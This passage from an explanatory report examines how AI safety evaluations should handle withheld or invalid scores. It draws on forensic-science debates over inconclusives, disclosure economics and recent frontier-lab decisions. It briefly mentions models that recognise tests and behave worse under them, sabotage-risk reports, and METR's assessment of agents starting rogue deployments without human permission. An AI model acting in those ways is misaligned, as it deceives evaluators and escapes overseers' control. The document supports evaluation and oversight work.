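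*AgentStripes* also shows that agents' final levels depend heavily on the gate thresholds. In 2,000 random variations of the scoring weights and similar settings, no trial changed more than one agent's final level. When the gate thresholds varied too, a typical trial changed the levels of ten agents. Naik and colleagues set those thresholds by their own judgement and haven't yet tested them against outcomes.

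Twelve of the 30 levels remained undetermined because the judges had not seen files they needed. Naik and colleagues report a range for these agents and use its lower end as the headline result. Nine agents therefore have a headline result of zero stripes, although none of them received a zero for any basic requirement. Naik and colleagues disclose that they adopted this rule for missing evidence after seeing the results under an earlier rule, which had put no agent at zero.

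### How to count a withheld score

Anyone who compares two tools has to decide whether a withheld score counts as a success, a failure or neither. Forensic scientists have argued about the same question for years. Firearms examiners compare the marks on two bullets and report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result.

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a study done for the FBI that tested 173 volunteer examiners. In 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns, the examiners made 961 correct eliminations and 20 false identifications, and called the other 1,861 inconclusive. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) describes four ways to calculate an error rate from such data.

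| Treatment of the 1,861 inconclusives | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not errors, but part of the total | 20 / 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Left out entirely | 20 / 981 | 2.0% |
| Half an error each | 950.5 / 2,842 | 33.4% |
| Errors | 1,881 / 2,842 | 66.2% |

Monson and colleagues used the first method, which gives the lowest figure. Writing about handwriting analysis, Kukucka (2022) objected in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that this method in effect treats inconclusives as correct. Leaving them out raised the false-positive rate in one study from 3.1% to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) replied in *Reply to Kukucka* that inconclusives aren't counted as correct, because they also lower the rate of correct decisions.

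The wider dispute is over what an inconclusive result means. Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that it should count as an error if the evidence was good enough to support a conclusion, and proposed using a panel of experts or the consensus in a study to determine when it was. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) reviews the replies. Arkes and Koehler, for example, held that an inconclusive describes the evidence, not the gun, so it can't be right or wrong about the gun. Monson and colleagues agree, and they distrust consensus as a standard. They cite a palm-print study in which individual examiners made 45 identifications where the consensus was exclusion. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

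The critics are right, though, that examiners have an incentive to call hard cases inconclusive. Suppose an examiner gets 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones wrong, and receives 100 of each. The error rate is 10.5%. By calling every hard case inconclusive, the examiner can cut it to 1% if inconclusives are left out of the total, or 0.5% if they are included, without getting any better at the work. As Swofford and colleagues point out, a method that always returns "inconclusive" has an error rate of zero. But counting every inconclusive as an error would push examiners to guess when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion.

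Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of outcomes for each true answer, and checking separately whether each inconclusive followed the written procedure. Anyone reporting on a safety tool should do the same. For the 200 categories above, the tool's false-alarm rate would be 5% if withheld scores stay in the total, 28% if they are left out and 87% if they count as errors. Readers can work out all three rates from the table, and can also see that most of the withheld scores were for good categories. Forensic inconclusives can also be informative. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found that they were evidence that the cartridge cases came from different guns, and so evidence of innocence.

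Planted faults avoid much of the dispute because the correct response is known. The tool should withhold the score of a broken run and publish the score of a sound one. In the firearms study, Monson and colleagues knew which gun had fired each bullet, but not which pairs had enough marks for a competent examiner to decide, so they didn't know when declining to decide was correct.

For ordinary runs, where nobody knows the right response, a method from Luby and Kadane could help. They compare how much the rate of inconclusives varies between examiners with how much it varies between items. The examiners are responsible if two of eight call everything inconclusive and the rest never do, while the item is responsible if all eight call it inconclusive. In the bullet data, examiners accounted for 74% of the inconclusives on different-gun pairs, counting only examiners willing to make eliminations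 from fine marks. In a fingerprint study, they accounted for only 6.5% on pairs from the same finger. If several tools assess the same safety runs, a tool that often withholds scores when the others publish them is probably too strict or has found something they missed, and the tester should look at those runs by hand.

People may also abstain more when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock cases into its examiners' routine work since 2015. Examiners sometimes recognised them, in one instance because a gun smelled too old. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports a later analysis which found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had spotted the test. Other researchers dispute that analysis, and the journal that published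 it has opened an investigation. Even so, if people make the final decision to withhold, the tester should hide some planted faults among their ordinary work, because doing so takes little effort.

### Coverage by category and language

A single coverage figure does not show where the withheld scores are. Suppose a tool schedules 60 scores for English, 30 for Spanish and 10 for Bengali, and publishes 58, 28 and 4. Overall coverage is 90%, but Bengali coverage is 40%. The rule doesn't mention language, but the Bengali scores may fail the same gates more often because the Bengali categories contain fewer requests, or because the tester has fewer human labels with which to check the grader.

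Research on classifiers that abstain gives good reason to expect this. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a model's uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so abstention can widen the gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) adds that this is easy to miss because abstaining usually improves average accuracy. These papers are about groups in general, not the languages in a safety test, but thin data for a language would have much the same effect.

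*AgentStripes* reports an example from software evaluation, where the odds that a capability went unassessed were 1.92 times as high for frameworks and developer kits as for other agents. Agents with better coverage also tended to score higher, but Naik and colleagues could not tell whether those agents were better built or the judges had seen more useful files. If a tool withheld most of its results for one language, an average over the published scores would have the same ambiguity.

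The tool should therefore report, for each category and language, how many scores it scheduled, published and withheld, with the reasons. It should not present an overall score as applying to Bengali if most of the Bengali results are missing. Writing more Bengali requests and paying for more Bengali labels would be better than loosening the gates for Bengali, which would fill the blanks with unreliable numbers. Improving the grader in Bengali would also help, since *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* found that abstention can work well when a model is equally accurate for every group before it abstains.

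## What to publish and decide when there is no score

A tool that withholds a score usually still has some usable results, such as answers that everyone agrees are harmful. The people who were waiting for the score still have to decide whether to release, buy or restrict the model, and a blank in a table doesn't help them do that.

### One confirmed answer

Suppose the 500-request run fails its grader check and the tool withholds the 5.0%. Two people then read one of the 22 answers labelled unsafe and agree that it gives real help with breaking into a company's network. That answer shows the model sometimes complies with such requests, whatever its true unsafe rate.

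A program is safe if no input will ever make it misbehave, however long it runs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) classes this as a Π₁ statement, a claim about every case. "Unsafe" is a Σ₁ statement, which claims only that at least one case exists, so one finite run that contains a violation proves it. A search that finds no violation does not prove a program safe, because under mild assumptions every computable rule for when to stop searching will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. Dijkstra made the practical version of this point in 1970, writing that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

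Most safety scores support a weaker claim than "never". One harmful answer refutes "the model never helps with break-ins" but not "fewer than 10% of its answers are unsafe". *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives each claim one of four statuses: supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim about a rate is supported only if the upper confidence bound is no higher than a limit fixed before the test, and is otherwise unresolved. For a 10% limit, 29 trials without a failure are enough to support the claim. Taken literally, the rule would leave the claim unresolved even for a model that gave 36 unsafe answers out of 40. A safety tool should call the claim refuted once the lower bound is above the limit.

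How much a harmful answer proves depends on why the tool withheld the score. If too many requests went missing, the answers that people have confirmed are still valid evidence. If the grader failed its check, each "unsafe" label is unconfirmed until someone reads the answer, since more than half of these labels may be false alarms. If the harness called an older model, the finding is valid but applies to that model. If the model recognised the test, the answer shows what the model can do but is weaker evidence about real use, because some models behave worse in tests.

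Confirmed answers can also reveal a pattern when the rates are too uncertain to publish. *SentryBench* (2026) tests how AI agents doing public-safety work respond to attacks. All seven attacks that succeeded, five against Claude Haiku and two against Claude Sonnet, made the agent under-react. An emergency service would want to know that even without a percentage.

### The record that replaces the score

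A tool that withholds a score should report whether the agent or the evaluation was at fault. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a scheme for recording evaluations of AI agents, gives each claim one of seven states. Only "pass" and "fail" count towards a score. Three others ("evidence invalid", "evidence incomplete" and "evaluator error") record that the evaluation failed, not the agent. The scheme also requires a claim to cite evidence from the run, and if an AI grader cites a passage that appears in no source, that passage never counts.

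The *SentryBench* testers reached GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter blocked 11 to 15 of the attack prompts in each condition before they reached the model. GPT-5's 0% attack success rate is therefore based on as few as 12 completed attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. The filter also blocked some reports of genuine emergencies. *SentryBench* points out that a fair comparison of deployed systems has to count those as failures to act, even though the filter caused them and not the model.

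For the 500-request run, suppose people have read all 22 answers that the grader labelled unsafe and confirmed nine of them. The record could then look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Share of the 500 requests that get an unsafe answer through the provider's public interface, with the filter on |
| State | Withheld |
| Failed gate | Grader check: 3 false alarms on 100 safe answers, so the false-alarm rate could be 8.5%, which is above the observed 5.0% |
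| Where the fault lay | The tester's grader |
| Coverage | 440 of 500 requests have a label, and people have checked 22 of those labels |
| Bounds | 1.8% to 91.4%, counting the 30 blocked requests as safe |
| Findings | Nine confirmed harmful answers, described by type without the dangerous details |
| Nearest claim the run does not support | "Fewer than 10% of these requests get an unsafe answer" |
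| Repair | People label the 460 stored answers, and the tester resends the ten requests that timed out |

The bounds are very wide because they use only the 30 blocks and the answers people have confirmed (9 unsafe and 13 safe). Printing them shows readers how little the run establishes without a reliable grader. The entry for the nearest unsupported claim follows a recommendation in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* to pair each headline claim with one. It is useful here because a buyer who sees "nine harmful answers in 500" may read it as a rate of 1.8%.

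A tester who wants one summary figure has to choose the denominator carefully. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) measures how well evidence supports the claims an AI system makes. It divides fully supported claims by all claims evaluated, so a system can't improve its score by making evidence inaccessible. Dividing unsafe answers by all 500 requests would have the opposite effect, because it counts every missing result as safe. Reporting the share of all 500 requests with a confirmed safe outcome avoids this problem, because missing results can only lower that share.

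Readers can use the repair entry to decide whether to wait. In the example, the buyer with the 10% limit probably should wait. If people read the other 418 labelled answers and found two more unsafe ones, about as many as the grader's error rates suggest, the total would be 11. Even if all 20 unlabelled answers and all ten timeouts then proved unsafe, the rate for these 500 requests would be 8.2%, which is below the buyer's limit.

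A second grader is sometimes enough to fill in missing grades. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their main grader had refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting those as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. They gave the 240 answers to a model from another developer, which graded them all and classed 167 as successful attacks. They didn't have to run the tested models again, but the second grader's accuracy also needs to be checked.

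Other failures call for a new test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results on an older set of forbidden requests, on which the agent avoided unsafe output 100% of the time in six of eight categories. OpenAI said that the set no longer gave a useful signal and that it planned to stop publishing those results. On a harder set modelled on real conversations, the agent scored 85.4% for sexual content involving minors, a problem that its 100% score on the old set gave readers no reason to suspect.

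Publishing a finding doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports by outside testers. It identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them the developer had published no specific, proportionate response that credited the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, and the study would not count those fixes. A tester can't force a reply, but the record can include a line for the developer's response, left blank if there is none.

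### Indexes and rankings with a gap

When a tool combines several tests into one index, readers can easily miss that a score was withheld. For example, an index might weight five tests equally, each scored from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Model B scores 85 on all five. Model A scores 90 on four and would have scored 40 on the fifth, which tests resistance to attacks, but the tool withheld that score.

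| Treatment of A's missing result | A's index | B's index |
|---|---|---|
| Average the other four tests | 90 | 85 |
| Count it as zero | 72 | 85 |
| Show the lowest and highest possible values | 72 to 92 | 85 |
| *With the true result, which nobody knows* | *80* | *85* |

Averaging the other four tests assumes that A would have done equally well on the fifth. This puts A first because the test that would have exposed its weakness broke down. Of the three treatments, only the range from 72 to 92 leaves open which model is safer.

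Medical imaging contests, where teams submit programs that analyse scans, commonly count a missing result as zero. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) says any contest ranking needs a rule for missing values, and that the usual choice is an unfavourable value. *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (2020) gave every missing case the worst possible value. This is fair when the missing result is the competitor's fault, and it stops teams from skipping hard cases. In a safety index, a zero would make sense if a developer had refused access to its model, but if the tester's grader broke, it would punish the developer for someone else's mistake.

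Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, looked for a neutral way to handle missing scores. They warn that the two common approaches, discarding data and ignoring whole tasks, can bias the results. Their method uses rankings instead of scores. If A beats B on a task and C has no result, C could have come first, second or third, so the method treats all three orders as equally likely, which places C second on average. It then adds up the positions across all tasks to produce the final ranking. In their tests on a benchmark of more than 131 million scores, the method handled missing results better than existing methods.

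Placing a model with a missing score in the middle of the ranking works well if the reason it's missing has nothing to do with how the model performed, for example because the model would have cost too much to run. But safety results are often missing for reasons that are related to performance. If a grader declines to label a model's most dangerous answers, that model is more likely to belong at the bottom than in the middle.

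A tool could also drop the fifth test for every model. Comparing the models on the remaining four tests would then be fair, and A would lead. But the index would no longer measure resistance to attacks, so it would need a different name.

A ranking can also hide missing results by leaving out models that have no score. If five of 25 models have no score, the model in third place among the other 20 could be anywhere from third to eighth. Putting the five at the bottom would also mislead readers, who will take them for the worst. The tool should keep them in the same table, show the range of positions each could occupy, and rank one model above another only when the missing results could not reverse their order. In the example, A would appear as "first or second".

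Artificial Analysis already does something similar for risks it chose not to test. It published a list of risk areas with its Safety Index and marked data protection, human-AI interaction and bias as "future scope", so readers can see that the index doesn't cover them. Evaluation tools should mark tests that break down during a run just as visibly.

### Four ways to decide without a score

Someone who needs a decision can fall back on one of four defaults. Each works in some circumstances and goes wrong in others.

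| Default | When it works | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as unsafe and add safeguards | Safeguards against the harm exist and cost little | They block legitimate users, or no good safeguard exists |
| Keep the last valid result | The model, its filter and the way people use it have not changed | The new version is more dangerous than the old one |
| Rely on other evidence | The evidence doesn't share the fault, and the rule for judging it is already fixed | People choose evidence that supports the decision they want |
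| Delay | The repair is known and fairly quick | The delay has no end, or competitors release similar models anyway |

Keeping the last valid result is the most tempting option because it requires no action. It may be reasonable for a week if a routine monthly test breaks down and nothing about the product has changed, but it is a poor choice for a new model. In *R-BED*, a supported claim holds only for the specified versions, conditions and time window, so it lapses when a new version arrives. If a buyer relies on an old score, the report should give the version and date next to it.

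The right default also depends on the harm. Suppose that the burden of safeguards is 1 unit and the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them is 100. If the safeguards work, they are worth having as soon as the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%, even if no test has proved that it is. If no effective safeguard exists, this calculation doesn't settle the decision, and the choice is between delaying release and using other evidence.

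### The precautionary safeguards of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. It had not determined whether the model needed them, but was concerned that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's policy required the higher standard if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below one, so a missing result led to more protection.

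The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3. If Anthropic had applied that last valid result to Opus 4, it would have released Opus 4 under the weaker ASL-2 Standard.

This precaution was practical because the new filters targeted a narrow class of weapons-related help and required only moderate extra computing, and Anthropic could remove them if later tests showed the model did not need them. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters might sometimes block legitimate questions. The security measures included more than 100 controls, among them limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow anyone trying to copy the model.

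Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a report critical of the company's conduct at the time, quotes Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional". Both words are a fair test of this default, because the decision has to come before proof of danger and stay open to change when a valid result arrives.

OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. According to the system card, the tests might understate the agent's abilities by failing to bring them out fully, or overstate them because the agent could find answers online instead of working them out.

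Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member as saying that release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review. OpenAI later took the same approach with gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, again without definitive evidence.

The two cases show that companies can release a product on schedule with an unresolved test if they have safeguards ready. Both companies had prepared theirs in advance. Safeguards are hard to prepare after a test has failed. Neither case shows that the precaution prevented harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

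### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4 for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. According to company results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so they no longer gave useful evidence that it was below the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on other evidence.

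One of those tests measured how much the model could speed up a piece of software. Anthropic's limit was a 300-fold speed-up, which represented 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with a new set of supporting tools. That was more than twice its result with the standard tools, so the standard result must have been below the limit. Because the choice of tools determined whether the model exceeded the limit, the test would fail the gate for scoring rules.

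Anthropic's decision rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. By its count, none of them thought that three months of work on the model's supporting tools would let it take over an entry-level researcher's job. But the initial answers were less clear:

| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unlikely, even with three months of improvements to its setup | 11 |
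| Likely with such improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic contacted the last five, several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. All five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The reported zero is apparently based on their revised views.

Inconsistent answers are a good reason to ask again, but the company followed up with only the five people whose answers pointed towards the threshold. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question or changed their minds. Mowshowitz wondered whether the five had in effect learned how important it was not to say yes. It would have been fairer to ask all 16 to explain their answers, and to decide beforehand how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold.

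He also objected to the question, which asked whether replacement was more likely than not. Ruling out a danger requires much more confidence than answering "no" to that question does. If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have reported zero out of 16.

Others were harsher. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the decision went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy, which would probably have required the company to pause development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the process "objectively nuts", though he added that Anthropic and its competitors faced almost no pressure to do better. Mowshowitz thought the release was correct and that the model was probably still below the threshold, but he complained that the same process might give the wrong answer for the next model.

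Anthropic had conceded part of this in its own documents, which place Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) maintained that the model did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that it had relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like" to reach that conclusion. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

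Because of that report, the dispute is smaller than it first appears. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. The sabotage report included much of what that case would have covered, so Anthropic took much of the precaution without declaring the threshold crossed. The declaration would still have mattered, because a company that makes one can't treat the required measures as optional.

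### What policies and laws provide

Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the statement on Opus 4.6. Before then, the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the company had added the required safeguards and carried out a further assessment.

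Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations ask a developer to make "a strong argument" that its model will not cause catastrophic harm. A developer whose key evaluation had failed would have trouble making that argument. But Anthropic doesn't commit to following these recommendations unconditionally, because it thinks that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. Its own commitments include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and publishing regular Risk Reports.

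The threshold for automated research is also much higher than the one used for Opus 4.6. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Today's models may be easier to place below this threshold than below the old one. But the company could struggle to recognise a doubling in time, because it would have to compare current progress with the earlier pace.

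GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep. But it also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. As OpenAI described it for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's framework commits the company to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from highly capable models. OpenAI showed with the agent's release that it could treat a model as highly capable without waiting for proof.

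The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept annual accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion. A listed company can't satisfy the rule by explaining why the audit failed. It has to supply the missing evidence and obtain an opinion. The same rule would suit safety tests that fail because a developer withheld access or records. It would be much harsher if the cause was a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as a model that recognises every test, because even a cooperative developer could not comply.

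California's SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The law doesn't require a valid test before release. A developer could presumably report that an assessment was inconclusive and still comply, but presenting it as a pass would risk breaking the rule against misleading statements.

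The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to setting a default decision. Signatories agree to put a model on the market only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that their evaluations failed to bring out the model's full abilities. An evaluation that yields no valid result should therefore make a signatory more cautious, although the code lets each company decide how wide the margin should be.

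## How the option of no score changes incentives

Once developers know how buyers and regulators respond to a missing score, some will prefer it to a bad one. A developer that hides a bad result can also claim that the tool withheld a score, if buyers cannot check. Economists have studied this kind of nondisclosure since the early 1980s, mainly in markets where sellers know more than buyers about product quality.

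### Why silence usually gives sellers away

Suppose every AI model has a verifiable safety score between 0 and 100, where higher is safer and all values are equally common. Each developer can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If every developer said nothing, buyers would assume that each model was average, at 50, so developers with scores above 50 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then realise that the unpublished scores were all below 50, with an average of 25, so developers with scores above 25 would publish too. The average unpublished score keeps halving in this way until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

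Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. If it held in practice, nobody would need a law to make developers disclose their results. But the argument assumes that publishing is free, that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and that buyers know every developer has a score. If a tool sometimes withholds scores, buyers can no longer know that every developer has one.

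### How a few failed runs hide many bad scores

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines this case for managers who sometimes have no information to disclose. In the safety example, suppose the tool withholds scores for a share p of models, for reasons unrelated to how safe they are. The other developers have a score and can publish or hide it. A buyer who sees no score can't tell whether the tool withheld it or the developer hid it.

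Developers will hide scores below some cut-off, t, written here as a fraction of 100. The blanks then consist of a share p of all models with an average of 1/2, and a share (1 − p) × t with an average of t/2. A buyer who understands this will value a model with a blank at

[p/2 + (1 − p) × t²/2] / [p + (1 − p) × t].

A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or hiding, so this value must equal t. Solving for t gives

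t = √p / (1 + √p).

| Scores the tool withholds (p) | Developers hide scores below | Models with a blank | Share of blanks that are hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 50% |

If p is the share of runs that fail, the share of models with a blank is always √p, so even a reliable tool lets many developers withhold low scores and pass them off as failed runs. Reducing failed runs from 4% to 1% only halves the share of models with a blank, from 20% to 10%.

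This hurts developers that did nothing wrong. If a model would have scored 90 but the grader broke, buyers value the model at 17 when p is 4%, because most of the other models with missing scores are bad. Its developer therefore has good reason to want buyers to know why the score is missing.

A public record showing that the tool withheld the score solves both problems. Buyers can value a model with such a record at 50, and they know that any other developer without a published score is hiding one. The original argument then applies to those developers, so they have to publish. If scoring fails more often for dangerous models, for example because a grader declines to label detailed instructions, buyers should value a model with a withheld score at less than 50. The record still distinguishes withheld scores from hidden ones, as long as it comes from the evaluator and the developer can't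 cause the failure.

### What buyers make of a blank

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people distrust silence as much as theory predicts. In a laboratory game, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it truthfully to a receiver or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should take silence to mean a 1.

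In practice, senders revealed good numbers and hid bad ones. How much they hid depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers, which encourages hiding. For example, suppose senders hide every 1 and 2, so the average hidden number is 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5 when no number is revealed, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it.

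Purchasing departments may be more careful than players in a laboratory. But buyers seldom learn how safe an unscored model was, so the market for AI models probably resembles the game without feedback.

In the earlier example, developers hide many more scores if some buyers misread a blank. Suppose that half of the buyers treat any blank as an average model, worth 50, while the other half reason correctly, and that developers care about the average of the two valuations. If the tool withholds 4% of scores, developers now hide every score below 36, instead of every score below 17. They would hide every score below 33 even if the tool never withheld one, so a public record can't solve the whole problem. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A leaderboard could do this by writing "the developer has a score and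 has not published it" in place of the number.

Some buyers wrongly treat every missing score as disqualifying. A purchasing form that requires a safety score excludes a model whose evaluator honestly withheld one, but accepts a model whose score came from a broken run. A purchasing officer may also find it easier to defend a bad choice if the model had a score.

If buyers reject every model without a score, even the developer of a safe model has a reason to avoid careful tools. The tool in the planted-fault example withheld scores for 10% of sound runs, so a safe model tested with it would have a one in ten chance of being rejected. The developer could avoid that risk by using a tool that always gives a score.

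### Breaking a gate, or trying until it passes

A developer controls much of what a test depends on. It can throttle the evaluator's requests until many time out, tighten its filter for the week of the test, replace the model halfway through, or end the evaluator's access. Any of these can make a run fail its coverage or version gate, and most also happen by accident.

Suppose that 4% of runs fail by accident, and that a developer with a weak model can cause a failure that looks the same. If this costs nothing, it works as well as hiding a score, and every developer below 17 will do it. A penalty helps, but less than one might expect:

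| Cost of causing a failure, in points of score | Developers cause a failure if their score is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 3 |
| 50 | 0 |

As the penalty rises, fewer developers cheat, so buyers are more likely to see a failed run as innocent and value it more highly. This makes cheating more attractive to the developers who still cheat. A moderate penalty therefore deters developers with mediocre models but not those with the worst models, which buyers most need to know about.

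A developer that wants a score can also repeat a faulty run until the gates miss the fault. The tool in the planted-fault example missed 15% of faults. If each repeat has an independent 15% chance of a miss, the developer has a 56% chance of getting a published score within five attempts and an 80% chance within ten. Repeating the run won't help if a gate reliably detects the fault, as it might with the wrong model version. But if the fault varies from run to run, as with truncated answers or an erratic grader, the gates will eventually miss it.

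### Shopping for a lenient tool

Developers can also change tools, and may shop for scores the way issuers of securities can shop for credit ratings. An issuer usually chooses and pays the agency that rates its security, and can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion before hiring the most favourable one.

In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz looked for signs that issuers had gone to several rating agencies and dropped the stricter ones. They studied structured finance, in which a bank pools loans and sells the pool in slices of differing risk. Agencies were more likely to downgrade a slice by January 2008 if only one agency had rated it, as one would expect if issuers had done this.

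*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), by John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang, points to a different problem. Among top-rated slices of one type of structured security, those rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Shopping alone would not predict this. The agencies also raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Griffin and colleagues call this catering, meaning that the agencies loosened their standards to keep the business, so issuers had less need to shop.

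The two studies used different samples and outcomes, and both mechanisms may have been at work. For safety tools, catering, in which tools loosen their gates to avoid losing customers, would be harder to stop than shopping. A buyer can prevent shopping by naming the tool that every bidder must use, or by asking for results from two tools. Neither step helps if all the tools have loosened their gates. Testing each tool on runs with planted faults would help, because it shows how often the tool catches a broken run, whatever its competitors do.

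A lenient safety tool can probably keep its reputation more easily than a lenient credit rating agency. Investors eventually find out whether a bond defaults, but nobody may ever find out that a model's safety score was wrong.

### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Unlike harness software, independent evaluators are under pressure because they need developers' cooperation for their next project. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies have provided access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. This access matters to METR's work, since 12 of the 15 assessments listed on the same page, from March 2023 to September 2026, were partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that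 let anyone download their models.

An evaluator that fears losing access to a developer's models may be tempted to call a bad result inconclusive, much as a firearms examiner can avoid errors by calling hard cases inconclusive. If the developer wants a good score for its launch, the same evaluator may be tempted to publish one that it should have withheld. Both mistakes favour the developer, so an evaluator can set the bar for publishing a score too high in one case and too low in another.

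Governments can also lose access to models. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI the models they launched on 22 September 2026 until US authorities had tested them. A missing UK result for those models would not be evidence about their safety. In Dye's terms, it would be another innocent blank, and unless UK AISI published the reason, other developers could use it to make their own missing results look innocent.

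### METR's silent exit option

METR's early 2026 pilot shows how an evaluator may give up part of the public record to obtain access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

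Each company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the release of any of its private information. METR first wrote a private report for each company, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw. The public report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew, because it would look the same as a company that never took part. Silent withdrawal therefore conceals even more than withholding a score, since readers can at least see that a score is missing.

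Companies could also redact their private information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR attributes such decisions partly to needing good working relationships with the companies.

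METR stands by its conclusions, and there is a reasonable case for the agreement it made with the companies. It did not need their approval for the public report, though it had needed approval for some earlier ones. The companies also disclosed more than in previous outside evaluations, and some might have refused to take part if they could not opt out.

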